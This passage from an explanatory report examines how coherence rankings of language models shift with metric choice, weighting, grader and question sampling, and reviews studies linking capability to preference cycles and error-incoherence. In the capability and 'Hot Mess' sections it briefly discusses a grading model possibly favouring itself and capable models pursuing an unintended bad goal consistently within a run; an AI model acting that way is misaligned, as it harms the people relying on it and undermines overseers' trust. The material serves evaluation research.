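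For other pairs, the order depends mainly on one choice. Nemotron-3 Super and GLM-4.5 Hybrid, both without reasoning, took the top two places on the average of all three scores. GLM leads in five of the same eight combinations and Nemotron in three. GLM leads in all four that leave out the trend test, but in only one of the four that include it. The index is 0.60 for the trend test and 0.07 for each of the other two choices. Which of these models is ahead therefore depends mainly on whether the trend test belongs in the score.

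With many indicators and options, there are too many combinations of choices to test, so analysts draw some at random. The example in *Sensitivity analysis* varies the weights by up to 25% either way and changes the scale and the method for filling in missing data. Each draw gives a new ranking, and the analyst reports each country's range of ranks. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) includes such ranges. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that every published rank in that index lay within its simulated 90% interval.

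That result shows that the publishers had not picked an unusual set of choices. It doesn't show that the ranks are precise, because a country ranked 20th would also pass if its interval ran from 10th to 40th. Intervals can also make the order of two models look less certain than it is. Both models may move up and down by several places while one stays ahead of the other in every draw, so the evaluator also needs to count how often one model in each pair ranks ahead of the other.

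### Kendall's tau and the pair it can hide

Researchers usually summarize how well two rankings agree with Kendall's tau. For rankings without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four models A, B, C and D make six pairs. If the original ranking is A, B, C, D and another is B, A, C, D, the winner changes, but five pairs agree and only one does not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The ranking A, B, D, C also has a τ of 0.67 with the original, although it only swaps the last two places.

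The share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2. Between the raw and min–max averages of the 16 ladder configurations, τ is 0.70, so 18 of the 120 pairs swap, including Opus and Mini. The more models there are, the less any single pair affects τ. With 100 models, swapping the top two in otherwise identical rankings would leave τ at 0.9996.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, carried out one of the more thorough published checks. They tested how well 13 models use financial data tools, scored each model on nine metrics and averaged the results. They then dropped each metric in turn. Dropping any of five metrics left the ranking unchanged, and dropping any of the other four swapped one pair of models. One swap among the 78 pairs gives a τ of 0.974 with the published ranking. Using the median, or giving equal weight to the group of three computed metrics and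 the group of six graded by a language model, also swapped one pair each. These checks did not vary the scale, but a new calculation from the published scores shows that all 13 models keep their places after min–max scaling.

This is far more stable than the ladder data, mainly because the metrics agree more. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on six of the nine. We can't expect a composite of conflicting coherence metrics to be as stable.

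Changing the grader reversed the order of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Sonnet was the original grader and also one of the 13 models being ranked. Under its own grading, it came second with 0.750, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.737. When Cao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro regrade everything, GPT-5.4 came second with 0.734 and Sonnet third with 0.731. They describe the ranking as essentially unchanged, and with a τ of 0.949 it is, but someone choosing between these two models would get a different answer from each grader.

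They also report no sign that graders favour their own family, because DeepSeek-V3.2 still ranked only tenth under the DeepSeek grader, but that does not test whether Sonnet favoured itself. The shift between the two models is only about 0.016, which is too small to be strong evidence either way.

### Resampling questions and rewording prompts

The checks so far treat the measured scores as fixed. A different set of questions would have produced slightly different scores, and a bootstrap estimates how much the ranking would change as a result. The evaluator draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size, then recomputes the ranking. This is repeated thousands of times. Every model should get the same questions in each draw, so that a hard question lowers all the scores together and has less effect on the order.

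Gordienko and colleagues ranked language models by pairwise majority on accuracy, speed and output length, then tested whether the rankings held across 10,000 samples of questions in each of 57 exam subjects. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, and the whole order stayed the same in 75.6%. When they recalculated only the speeds, the figures rose to 98.2% and 95.9%, so most of the instability came from accuracy and output length.

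These averages cover only the 3,825 cases where majority produced a ranking. It produced none in another 906 cases, so the averages measure how stable a majority ranking is once it exists, not how often an evaluator will get one.

The same study also tested whether results held when each model's speed could change independently by a limited amount. It counted a winner as safe only if no permitted combination of changes could displace it. With changes of up to 1%, 98.2% of winners and 95.7% of whole rankings were safe. With changes of up to 10%, those figures fell to 85.5% and 67.3%. This test is stricter than the bootstrap because a single combination that alters the result is enough to fail.

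For the ladder data, it is safer to resample whole ladders than individual curves. Each configuration has 3,000 curves, 30 per ladder, and curves that share a ladder may rise or fall together. Topic clearly matters, since average strict monotonicity among configurations with reasoning ranged from 39% on personal freedom to 89% on life and species. The standard error of Opus's 80.1% would be about 0.7 points if all 3,000 curves were independent, but about 4 points if the curves from each ladder always passed or failed together.

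GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning is only 0.6 points behind Opus on strict monotonicity, so first place could easily change with another hundred ladders. Opus's 26-point lead over Mini on that metric is well beyond this kind of noise. Its lead over Mini on the raw mean is only 1.3 points, because a gain of 28.3 points and a loss of 24.3 nearly cancel out before the total is divided by three. A new set of ladders might remove that lead even if the scoring stayed the same.

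The wording of the grading instructions can affect a ranking more than the sample of questions does. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had language models grade the answers of four other models, using five versions of the instructions that were meant to be equivalent. Human annotators mostly agreed that they were. All five versions gave the same ranking when the judges graded replies in everyday dialogues. When they graded the correctness of answers to reading questions, the models' rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between versions, and the average τ was 0.18. GPT-4o ranged from first place to third, and a Qwen model from first to fourth.

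Surprisingly, the ranking was least stable on the task with reference answers. With only four models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers τ from 1 to 0.67, so the exact values are less informative than the difference between tasks. That difference makes stability on one task poor evidence of stability on another.

Subasic and colleagues changed the instructions to the grader. Most coherence metrics do not need a grader because the researcher counts the model's choices, so the corresponding test is to reword the questions that the ranked models answer. This needs care if the composite already includes a metric for invariance to wording, since a model that reacts to rewording has already lost points for it. The evaluator can write new questions and paraphrases, recompute the whole composite, including the invariance metric, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

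### Can an analyst manufacture fragility?

A critic could object that this procedure makes it too easy to discredit a ranking. Unless one model scores at least as well as the other on every metric, some set of weights will reverse their order, so an analyst who dislikes a result can keep adding sets of weights to the test until one reverses it.

The objection is right about what is mathematically possible. If we leave out the trend test and compare Opus and Mini on direct accuracy, strict monotonicity and R², Opus no longer dominates, because Mini leads on accuracy by 0.2 points. But Mini leads on a weighted average only if accuracy gets about nine tenths of the weight, whether the scores are raw or min–max scaled. The accuracy gap is roughly eight answers out of 4,200. Nobody has a good reason to let those eight answers outweigh Opus's 26-point lead on the main score, so that weighting should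 not be on the list of reasonable choices, and the pair counts as stable.

*Sensitivity analysis* recommends testing an alternative way of building the index only if it is plausible and fits the index's purpose. Its example is ranking the countries on each indicator, which discards the size of an exceptional performance. If the index is supposed to reward exceptional performance, ranks are not a reasonable alternative, however common they are elsewhere. Likewise, the intended use of the model can rule out the minimum or the arithmetic mean as a way to combine coherence metrics.

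An evaluator's purpose won't always settle which metrics to combine. Opus and Mini swap places in the table of eight combinations only if the evaluator treats a high share of significant trends as good in itself. There are strong reasons not to, since a model with firm priorities can have a low share. But including the trend test isn't absurd if the evaluator wants the score to reflect whether a model responds to the ladder at all. The practical remedy is to publish the result for each combination, with the reason for including it. A reader who rejects the trend test can then ignore the top row of the table and see that Opus leads in every other row.

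Writing the list before seeing the results also stops the analyst from searching for the one combination that gives the desired answer. It protects against tests designed to make a ranking look solid too, such as trying ten nearly identical rules, or varying the weights by 1%, and reporting that nothing changed. Even a list made in good faith leaves out choices that nobody thought to vary, so the ranking is at least as unstable as the test shows.

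A stable ranking can still be a bad one. The OECD handbook's answer to whether robustness is enough to guarantee a sensible composite is "Certainly not", and it puts a sound theoretical framework first. A score made from four versions of the same transitivity test would probably pass every check in this procedure, but it would not measure whether a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question.

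## Judging claims that more capable models are more or less coherent

A scoring choice that reverses the order of two models can also reverse a trend across many models. A capability-coherence claim is a claim that coherence rises or falls as models become more capable. Researchers use such trends to predict how future AI systems will behave. If coherence rises with capability, a future system with a bad goal may pursue it consistently, whereas if coherence falls, the system's failures are more likely to be erratic.

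Four studies appear to disagree. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found more coherent preferences in more capable models, while Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models' errors are sometimes less consistent than those of smaller models.

| Study | Metric | Models | Measure of capability | Result as capability rises |
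|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Cyclic triples, confidence, fit of a utility function | 23 | Score on MMLU | All three improve |
| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error due to variance | Three families of language models | Number of parameters | Falls on easy questions, mostly level or rising on the hardest |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Strict monotonicity | Three sizes of GPT-5.4 | Size | Highest for the middle size |
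| Wang and colleagues | Cyclic triples | 20 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fewer cycles, though less clearly for job tasks |

### Fewer cycles or less noise

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. The share of random triples with a cycle fell steeply as MMLU scores rose, and was below 1% in the largest models. More capable models also chose between options more confidently, which the researchers used as a proxy for completeness.

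Their third result is that a utility function fits the choices of larger models better. They assume that the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with a variance σ², so that

probability of picking x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. In their view, the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases, which is why they built the value ladders.

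The three results are also less independent than they look, because greater confidence can reduce cycles on its own. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and follows that ranking with probability p on each pair. One set of three answers forms the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" with probability p × p × (1 − p), and the opposite cycle with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. Adding these gives

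probability of a cycle = p(1 − p).

If a model has a fixed ranking and each answer independently follows it 60% of the time, its answers about three options will form a cycle 24% of the time. That falls to 9% if it follows the ranking 90% of the time, and to about 1% at 99%. A researcher who used the majority of many answers would find no cycles in all three cases. A decline in cycles among individual answers may therefore mean that more capable models have better-ordered preferences, or only that they follow equally ordered preferences with less noise. Counting cycles in majority answers as well would help to distinguish the two.

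### Cycles in tasks the models had to perform

Wang and colleagues looked for the same trend in choices with consequences. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an independent testing firm, because many of their models scored near the maximum on MMLU. Their 20 models scored from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on the index.

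In one experiment, a model chose one of two questions, mostly real ones from Quora, and answered it. In another, it chose between two tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work tasks, and started on the one it chose. The pairs form 2,400 possible triples of questions and 1,680 triples of tasks.

On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle probability was −0.67 (p < 0.01), so more capable models tended to have fewer cycles. Six other measures of capability gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. For the GDPval tasks, the same six measures gave correlations between −0.41 and −0.63.

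Part of this trend could come from position bias. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's position bias on the Elo scale, then repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was at least 200 points. A bias of 200 points means that a model choosing between two equally attractive options picks the same position about 76% of the time.

| Experiment | Models left | Correlation with capability | p |
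|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| GDPval tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

The Quora trend mostly holds, although its rank correlation weakens from −0.65 to −0.43 and is no longer statistically significant. The GDPval trend becomes weak. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position bias may have inflated it, but they still consider the unfiltered results more representative because they regard a cycle as incoherent whatever its cause.

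That reasoning is sound if the claim is about how models behave, because cycles in a model's choices affect anyone who lets it choose between tasks, whatever causes them. The reasoning is weaker if the claim is that capable models have better-ordered values, because a model can have a clear ranking of tasks and still pick the first option whenever two tasks are close in that ranking.

Filtering also removes seven models from the GDPval analysis, including five of the eight least capable and both of the bottom two. This narrows the range of capability, which usually weakens a correlation, and leaves only 13 models. The 95% confidence interval around −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, which includes both a strong decline in cycles and a moderate increase. The filtered result is therefore too uncertain to confirm the trend or to count as evidence that it is absent.

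Measuring position bias instead of cycles gives a similar but weaker trend. Position bias is a failure of invariance, and Wang and colleagues publish its size for every model. A new calculation from their figures gives a rank correlation between capability and the size of the bias of about −0.42 on Quora and −0.49 on GDPval, so more capable models tend to show less position bias.

However, the more capable models also tended to be the ones that could reason before answering. The 11 reasoning models averaged 42 on the capability index, and the other nine averaged 26. The reasoning models also had much less position bias, at 94 points against 230 on Quora and 101 against 417 on GDPval. On Quora, the correlation between capability and bias nearly disappears among the reasoning models (0.04) and is weak among the others (−0.20). On GDPval, it remains at −0.50 among the reasoning models but is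 only −0.13 among the others. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that some of the apparent effect of capability comes from reasoning.

### Three sizes of one model

Comparing models from one family removes many of the differences between developers. Ajayi and colleagues did this with the small (Nano), medium (Mini) and full-size versions of GPT-5.4. The table lists the models' scores from the ladder experiment in order of size.

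| Metric | Reasoning | Nano | Mini | Full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity (%) | Off | 25.3 | 54.1 | 41.3 |
| Strict monotonicity (%) | On | 58.2 | 74.3 | 58.6 |
| Isotonic R² | Off | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.880 |
| Isotonic R² | On | 0.928 | 0.962 | 0.914 |
| Significant rising trend (%) | Off | 86.1 | 82.3 | 77.2 |
| Significant rising trend (%) | On | 76.8 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Higher step preferred in direct comparison (%) | Off | 95.8 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
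| Higher step preferred in direct comparison (%) | On | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |

A researcher could use this table to support almost any claim about how coherence changes with capability. As model size increases, accuracy in direct comparisons rises steadily and the trend test result falls steadily, while strict monotonicity and R² are highest for Mini. Ajayi and colleagues treat strict monotonicity as the main measure and conclude that coherence does not simply grow with scale.

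With reasoning on, Mini leads the full-size model by 15.7 points on strict monotonicity, and the choice of ladders probably doesn't explain the lead. Even if all 30 curves from a ladder always passed or failed together, the gap would be more than twice its standard error. But the trend test shows that larger versions respond less often to the ladder steps, and because flat curves pass strict monotonicity, the metric may inflate the scores of some sizes more than others.

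Models outside the family also show little sign of a trend. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 are at opposite ends of the capability range that Wang and colleagues tested, but their strict monotonicity is almost the same, at 60.0% for Llama and 58.6% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

Ajayi and colleagues warn that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. They speculate that distillation makes the smaller model's values more coherent, but they do not test this. If they are right, Mini's lead would reflect how OpenAI trained it and would not show that smaller models are naturally more coherent.

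Reasoning had a larger effect than size in this family. Nano with reasoning scored 58.2%, well above the full-size model without reasoning. Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models that the study tested both with and without it. The exception was GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### When errors vary from one attempt to the next

Hägele and colleagues studied questions that have a correct answer, and asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They split its error into two parts:

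error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. Their metric is

error-incoherence = variance / error.

They calculate it for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. The result is 0 if every error is perfectly consistent and 1 if all the error comes from variation between attempts. They collected at least 30 answers per question.

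The metric measures the composition of the error and ignores how large it is, as two invented models show.

| Invented model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

The larger model has a quarter of the smaller model's error and half its variance, so its answers are both more accurate and more consistent. Its error-incoherence is still twice as high, because bias fell faster than variance. If the metric were variance, the larger model would rank as more coherent.

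The ratio also depends on how the model is used. Averaging five independent answers from the larger model would cut its variance to 0.01 and leave its bias unchanged, so error-incoherence would fall from 50% to 17%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged.

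To study scale, the researchers tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, using longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty. Accuracy was indeed lower on the questions that took longer reasoning.

Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, because variance fell more slowly than bias. The researchers call this trend noisy. The results on GPQA were similar. Google's Gemma 3 followed the same pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

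The clearest result concerns reasoning length rather than model size. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. It was also higher when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about the same question, even though accuracy barely changed. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning can therefore go with either higher or lower error-incoherence, depending on whether the model happens to run long or the user sets a larger budget.

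### The dispute over error-incoherence

Critics first objected to the name "incoherence". A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, so its errors count as perfectly coherent. A superhuman model with tiny errors would count as highly incoherent if most of that error were variance. Hägele and colleagues accepted the broken-model example and agreed that the word had caused confusion. In a revised summary, they use "error incoherence" and explain that it describes what errors look like, not how often they occur.

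The researchers defended the metric's relevance to safety by arguing that if a powerful model's failures are mostly variance, it will not pursue the same unintended goal in every run, which makes the failures less dangerous than consistent ones. But variance between runs is weak evidence about consistency within a run. A model could adopt a different bad goal each time and pursue it competently until the run ended. The researchers agreed that consistency of errors within a run is a separate question, which they had not studied.

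Critics also objected that the paper's abstract highlights settings in which larger models are more incoherent, although error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the comparisons. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. The researchers replied that whether incoherence rises with size depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of their three settings showed a clear rise. The revised summary calls the relationship "inconsistent".

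The two settings with a clear rise are the least like an ordinary test of language models. One is a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, organisations and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group judged whether each entity seems to pursue a single consistent set of goals, which error-incoherence does not measure.

In the other, the researchers trained small networks of up to about 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. But the networks always gave their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts. The mixed results from real language models are better evidence about language models.

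Critics also questioned what bias means in the experiment with small networks. The smallest networks miss the target because they cannot follow the correct path, not because they aim at something else. Bias due to lack of skill will shrink as models improve, but that doesn't show that bias due to a wrong goal will shrink too. Hägele and colleagues similarly distinguish between a model's deviation from its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They expect that gap to dominate in capable models if developers specify goals badly.

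A different objection to the finding on reasoning length is that a long chain of reasoning may be able to support more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty but does not rule out this explanation.

### How accuracy can drive the result

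Error-incoherence is also tied to accuracy, which makes it hard to compare models of different ability. Take a question with two possible answers that a model gets right in a fraction a of its attempts. Score a correct answer as (1, 0) and a wrong one as (0, 1). The squared distance between a wrong answer and the correct one is 2, so the average error is 2(1 − a). The model's average answer is (a, 1 − a), so its squared bias is 2(1 − a)². Therefore

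error-incoherence = 1 − 2(1 − a)² / 2(1 − a) = a.

For a single question with two possible answers, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy. If a model improves from 50% to 90% correct, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, and so does its self-agreement, the stability metric. The same answers therefore make the model less coherent by the first metric and more coherent by the second.

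Across several questions, error-incoherence is an average of the accuracies that gives more weight to questions with more errors. This weighting alone could produce the split between easy and hard questions. The table gives an invented example with ten questions in each group.

| Questions | Smaller model's accuracy | Larger model's accuracy | Error-incoherence, smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
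| Easy | 60% on all ten | 100% on nine, 10% on one | 60% to 10% |
| Hard | 10% on all ten | 50% on all ten | 10% to 50% |

On the easy questions, the larger model's only remaining errors are on a question it nearly always gets wrong, so they look systematic. On the hard questions, the smaller model was reliably wrong and the larger one is right half the time, so its errors look random. The only change in both groups is that the larger model is more accurate. This equality does not hold exactly in the real tests, because most have four options and the main results use a logarithmic measure of error. But anyone comparing models with different accuracy still needs to rule out accuracy as the explanation before attributing the pattern to coherence.

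Researchers have already found this problem in measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that standard calibration scores favour accurate models. If a model always states a confidence of q and is right a fraction a of the time, its expected calibration error is |a − q|. Two models that always state 90% confidence have errors of 0.30 and 0.10 if they are right 60% and 80% of the time, although they express confidence in the same way.

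Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and models with and without reasoning, on five sets of questions. Larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.67. They then controlled for accuracy in three ways:

- They compared two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This typically kept 78% of the questions.
- They reweighted one model's right and wrong answers to match the other model's accuracy.
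- They had both models judge the same set of candidate answers.

After reweighting, many apparent advantages shrank, and the researchers found 265 cases in which the model that had looked better calibrated came out worse. In an invented example, model A always states 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so its calibration error is 0.15. Model B always states 80% and is right 60% of the time, so its error is 0.20. To match B's accuracy, the evaluator gives A's right answers a weight of 0.75 and its wrong ones a weight of 2. This raises A's error to 0.35, so B is now the better calibrated model.

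Controlling for accuracy does not always give a fairer answer. A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to 60% accuracy gives it an error of 0.20. The adjusted score shows how confident a model is when it is right and when it is wrong, while the raw score shows whether a user can rely on its stated confidence. An evaluator should choose the score that fits the claim being judged, and report both if they lead to different conclusions.

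Most preference tests have no correct answers, so accuracy can't confound them directly. The nearest equivalent to accuracy is how strongly a model prefers one option to another. A model with weak preferences between tasks will answer less consistently and produce more cycles. An evaluator could apply the first of the three controls here by comparing two models only on pairs of options where their preferences are about equally strong.

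### What else changes with capability

Benchmark scores, model size and release date are stand-ins for capability. In the data from Wang and colleagues, release date predicts cycles on the Quora questions about as well as the main index does, with a correlation of −0.69. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one benchmark, but anything else that changed over the same period could explain it, including training methods and the spread of reasoning. The 20 models come from only ten developers, with four each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from one developer probably share training methods, so these 20 provide less evidence than 20 unrelated models would.

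Model size is also distinct from capability, because a newer small model can be more capable than an older large one. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 give only three points on a curve. Comparing models from different developers gives more points but controls less for other differences between the models.

Difficulty for models can also differ from difficulty for people. Hägele and colleagues found that reasoning length on GPQA did not clearly follow human difficulty labels, although different models tended to reason longest about the same questions. Their "hard" questions are therefore the ones that are hard for models, and a study that used the human labels could group the questions differently and find a different trend.

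Testing the same model with and without reasoning, as Ajayi and colleagues did, is the best way to separate the effects of reasoning and capability. Doing this across models of widely varying capability would show whether more capable models still have fewer cycles when reasoning is held constant.

### Which findings conflict

The same model could have both the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found and the many failed curves in the ladder experiment. Each curve has seven steps, which form 21 pairs. Each pair makes a triple with the comparison statement, so each curve has 21 chances to contain a cycle. If 1% of these triples were cyclic, up to 21% of curves could contain a cycle. The best configuration, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, fails on 19.9% of curves.

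A curve can also fail without any cycle. If a model picks the ladder statement 90% of the time at one step and 85% at the next, the curve drops, but the model still prefers the ladder statement at both steps. This drop breaks Chawla and colleagues' stricter condition that preferences should not weaken along a chain, but it doesn't add to a count of cycles.

The disagreement is mainly over interpretation. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Ajayi and colleagues reply that models with coherent values would also respond consistently when an option improves, and that even the most capable models often do not. If "coherent" includes this requirement, Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion is too broad. But Ajayi and colleagues' results do not refute the reported fall in cycles, because they did not measure cycles among unrelated outcomes. Testing the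 three sizes of GPT-5.4 on both metrics, with the same outcomes, would show whether the two trends diverge.

The filtered and unfiltered results from Wang and colleagues do not conflict. The unfiltered results describe the choices a user would see. The filtered results are an attempt to find out whether the trend exists apart from strong position bias, but they include too few models to establish this.

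Error-incoherence differs from all of these measures because it can only be measured against a correct answer, and a preference between two tasks has none. A model could rank 500 outcomes without any cycles and still give a different wrong answer each time it tries the same hard physics problem. The results of Hägele and colleagues therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that preferences become more transitive.

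The best-supported claim about capability and coherence is that, among the models tested up to mid-2026, more capable ones made fewer cyclic choices. This pattern was clear for hypothetical outcomes and Quora questions but less clear for job tasks. It is still unknown how much reasoning, better-ordered preferences and less noise each contributed to the decline.

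## Reporting coherence results without misleading readers

Publishing only one coherence metric can mislead readers even when the result is accurate. With reasoning off, each of the three sizes of GPT-5.4 comes first on a different metric: direct accuracy, strict monotonicity or the trend test. A report could therefore name any of the three as the most coherent, depending on which metric it included, and readers would have no way to notice.

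### What to publish

Most published advice on reporting concerns AI tests in general. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to state their purpose and define what they are measuring before they start, and to measure each component of it separately. It covers automated tests of capability but leaves out tests of how models tend to behave. Coherence metrics are closer to the second kind, so applying the advice to them extends it beyond the tests it covers.

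The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 2026 on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the test covers. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a template for documenting evaluations, includes baselines and checks of whether arbitrary choices change the result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) derives a reporting framework from 52 papers on evaluation practice.

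The checklist below combines this advice with the OECD handbook's. "Inference" marks items that follow from the ranking reversals in published coherence scores.

| What to publish | Error it helps to prevent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the score and the definition of coherence | Using the score for a decision it doesn't fit | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
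| Every metric separately, with its formula | Missing a serious weakness behind a good total | OECD |
| Which direction is better on each metric, and why | Counting a change as an improvement when it may not be one | Inference |
| The uncertainty of each score and of the gaps between models | Treating noise as a difference | ExecutiveGov on the NIST draft, *Eval Factsheets* |
| Baselines, including a random chooser | Being impressed by a score that chance would produce | *Eval Factsheets*; the random chooser is an inference |
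| Temperature, reasoning setting and prompts | Comparing scores from different tests | Reuel and colleagues |
| The comparison set and the rule for choosing it | Overlooking a third model that decides the order of two others | Inference |
| The scale, weights and aggregation rule, with reasons | Taking a scoring choice for a fact about the models | OECD |
| Which choices came before the results | Trusting a combination that someone picked for its winner | Reuel and colleagues |
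| Every pair whose order is unsettled, and what reverses it | Relying on an order that another reasonable method would reverse | Inference, extending the OECD's advice on robustness |

Current practice falls well short of this. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

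Publishing every score also lets readers check the arithmetic. Ajayi and colleagues report the average strict monotonicity of their 16 configurations as 59.5% in a table but 58.1% in a chart caption. Averaging the individual scores gives 59.5%.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) shows that uncertainty can be reported briefly. In this benchmark, a language model judged research ideas from four other models, seeing each of 1,200 pairs in both orders. The order changed the verdict in 250 pairs, so the paper reports those separately and ranks the models on the other 950. The pairs came in 200 related groups, and resampling whole groups gave intervals 11–27% wider than resampling single pairs. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 samples. In a coherence evaluation, the 250 pairs would themselves be a result, because the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 79% of pairs.

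An evaluator can publish a dated plan to show which choices were made before the results were known. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, recorded the expected direction and size of 13 results before scoring any test data, along with the wording to use for any that failed. Nine came out exactly as specified. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) also fixed the comparison set in advance. Its plan, dated 25 March 2026, defined which future models would qualify, and the researchers then tested six that came out later. A developer can't tune such a comparison set to favour a particular model, because nobody knows the scores when the rule is set.

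### Alternatives to a full ranking

The simplest alternative to a combined score is a profile, which lists each model's score on every metric separately. It suits metrics that measure different things, such as transitivity and negation agreement. But a reader who has to choose a model will still combine the scores, probably by rough impression, with weights that nobody can inspect.

A partial order ranks one model above another only when the first dominates the second. In the ladder data, this leaves most pairs unordered if the trend test is included and about a third if it isn't. Dominance ignores the size of a gap, so a lead of 0.1 points on one metric can leave a pair unordered. An evaluator can treat gaps no larger than a stated margin as ties, but then has to check for cycles. If A leads B by two points on one metric and trails by one on two others, a one-point margin puts A ahead of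 B. In the same way, B can rank ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

For readers who only want to know which models to consider, a shortlist of the models that no other model dominates may be enough. On strict monotonicity and R², only four of the 16 configurations qualify: Opus 4.6 with reasoning, GLM-4.5 Hybrid without it, GPT-5.4 Mini with it and Nemotron-3 Super without it. No positive weights can rank any of the other twelve first. Including the trend test, the disputed metric, leaves many more pairs unordered but adds only one configuration to the shortlist, Nemotron with reasoning.

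A full ranking can be reasonable if the use is known and the score's name includes it. With a name like "expected loss per 1,000 trades" rather than "coherence index", readers can tell what the weights represent and when the score stops applying.

### Reporting as much order as the metrics support

Gordienko and colleagues offer a procedure for metrics that disagree. They first test for the patterns, such as single-peaked rankings, that guarantee a consistent majority result. If the metrics fit none of them, three steps remain:

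1. Compare every pair of models by majority of the metrics. If the results form a complete ranking without contradictions, report it.
2. If they don't, look for a model that beats every other model, and report that model.
3. If there isn't one, report the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, together with the conflicting results inside the group. The priorities of the application can then decide between its members.

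In their main data, majority rule gave no complete ranking in 906 cases, but 140 of those still had a clear winner. The third step is often informative. In the OpenML collection of older machine-learning models, 19 of the 80 datasets had no winner, and in 18 of those 19 the group was smaller than the full list.

The second step is necessary for the ladder data when the metrics are strict monotonicity, R² and the trend test. These metrics give no complete ranking, because GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning beats Opus without reasoning, Opus beats Ministral 3B, and Ministral beats Mini. But Nemotron without reasoning beats all 15 others, since it has the highest R² and the highest share of significant trends.

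That result needs a warning because GLM-4.5 Base is second on both of those metrics, and so ranks above the other 14 configurations, even though nine in ten of its curves contain a drop. The procedure shows what the chosen metrics agree on, but a reader still has to decide whether they were the right metrics.

When direct accuracy replaces R², the group in the third step includes all 15 configurations, but an evaluator can still cut it to eight by removing every configuration that another one dominates. Gordienko and colleagues do not include this step, but it removes only configurations that no set of positive weights could rank first.

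### The case for a single number

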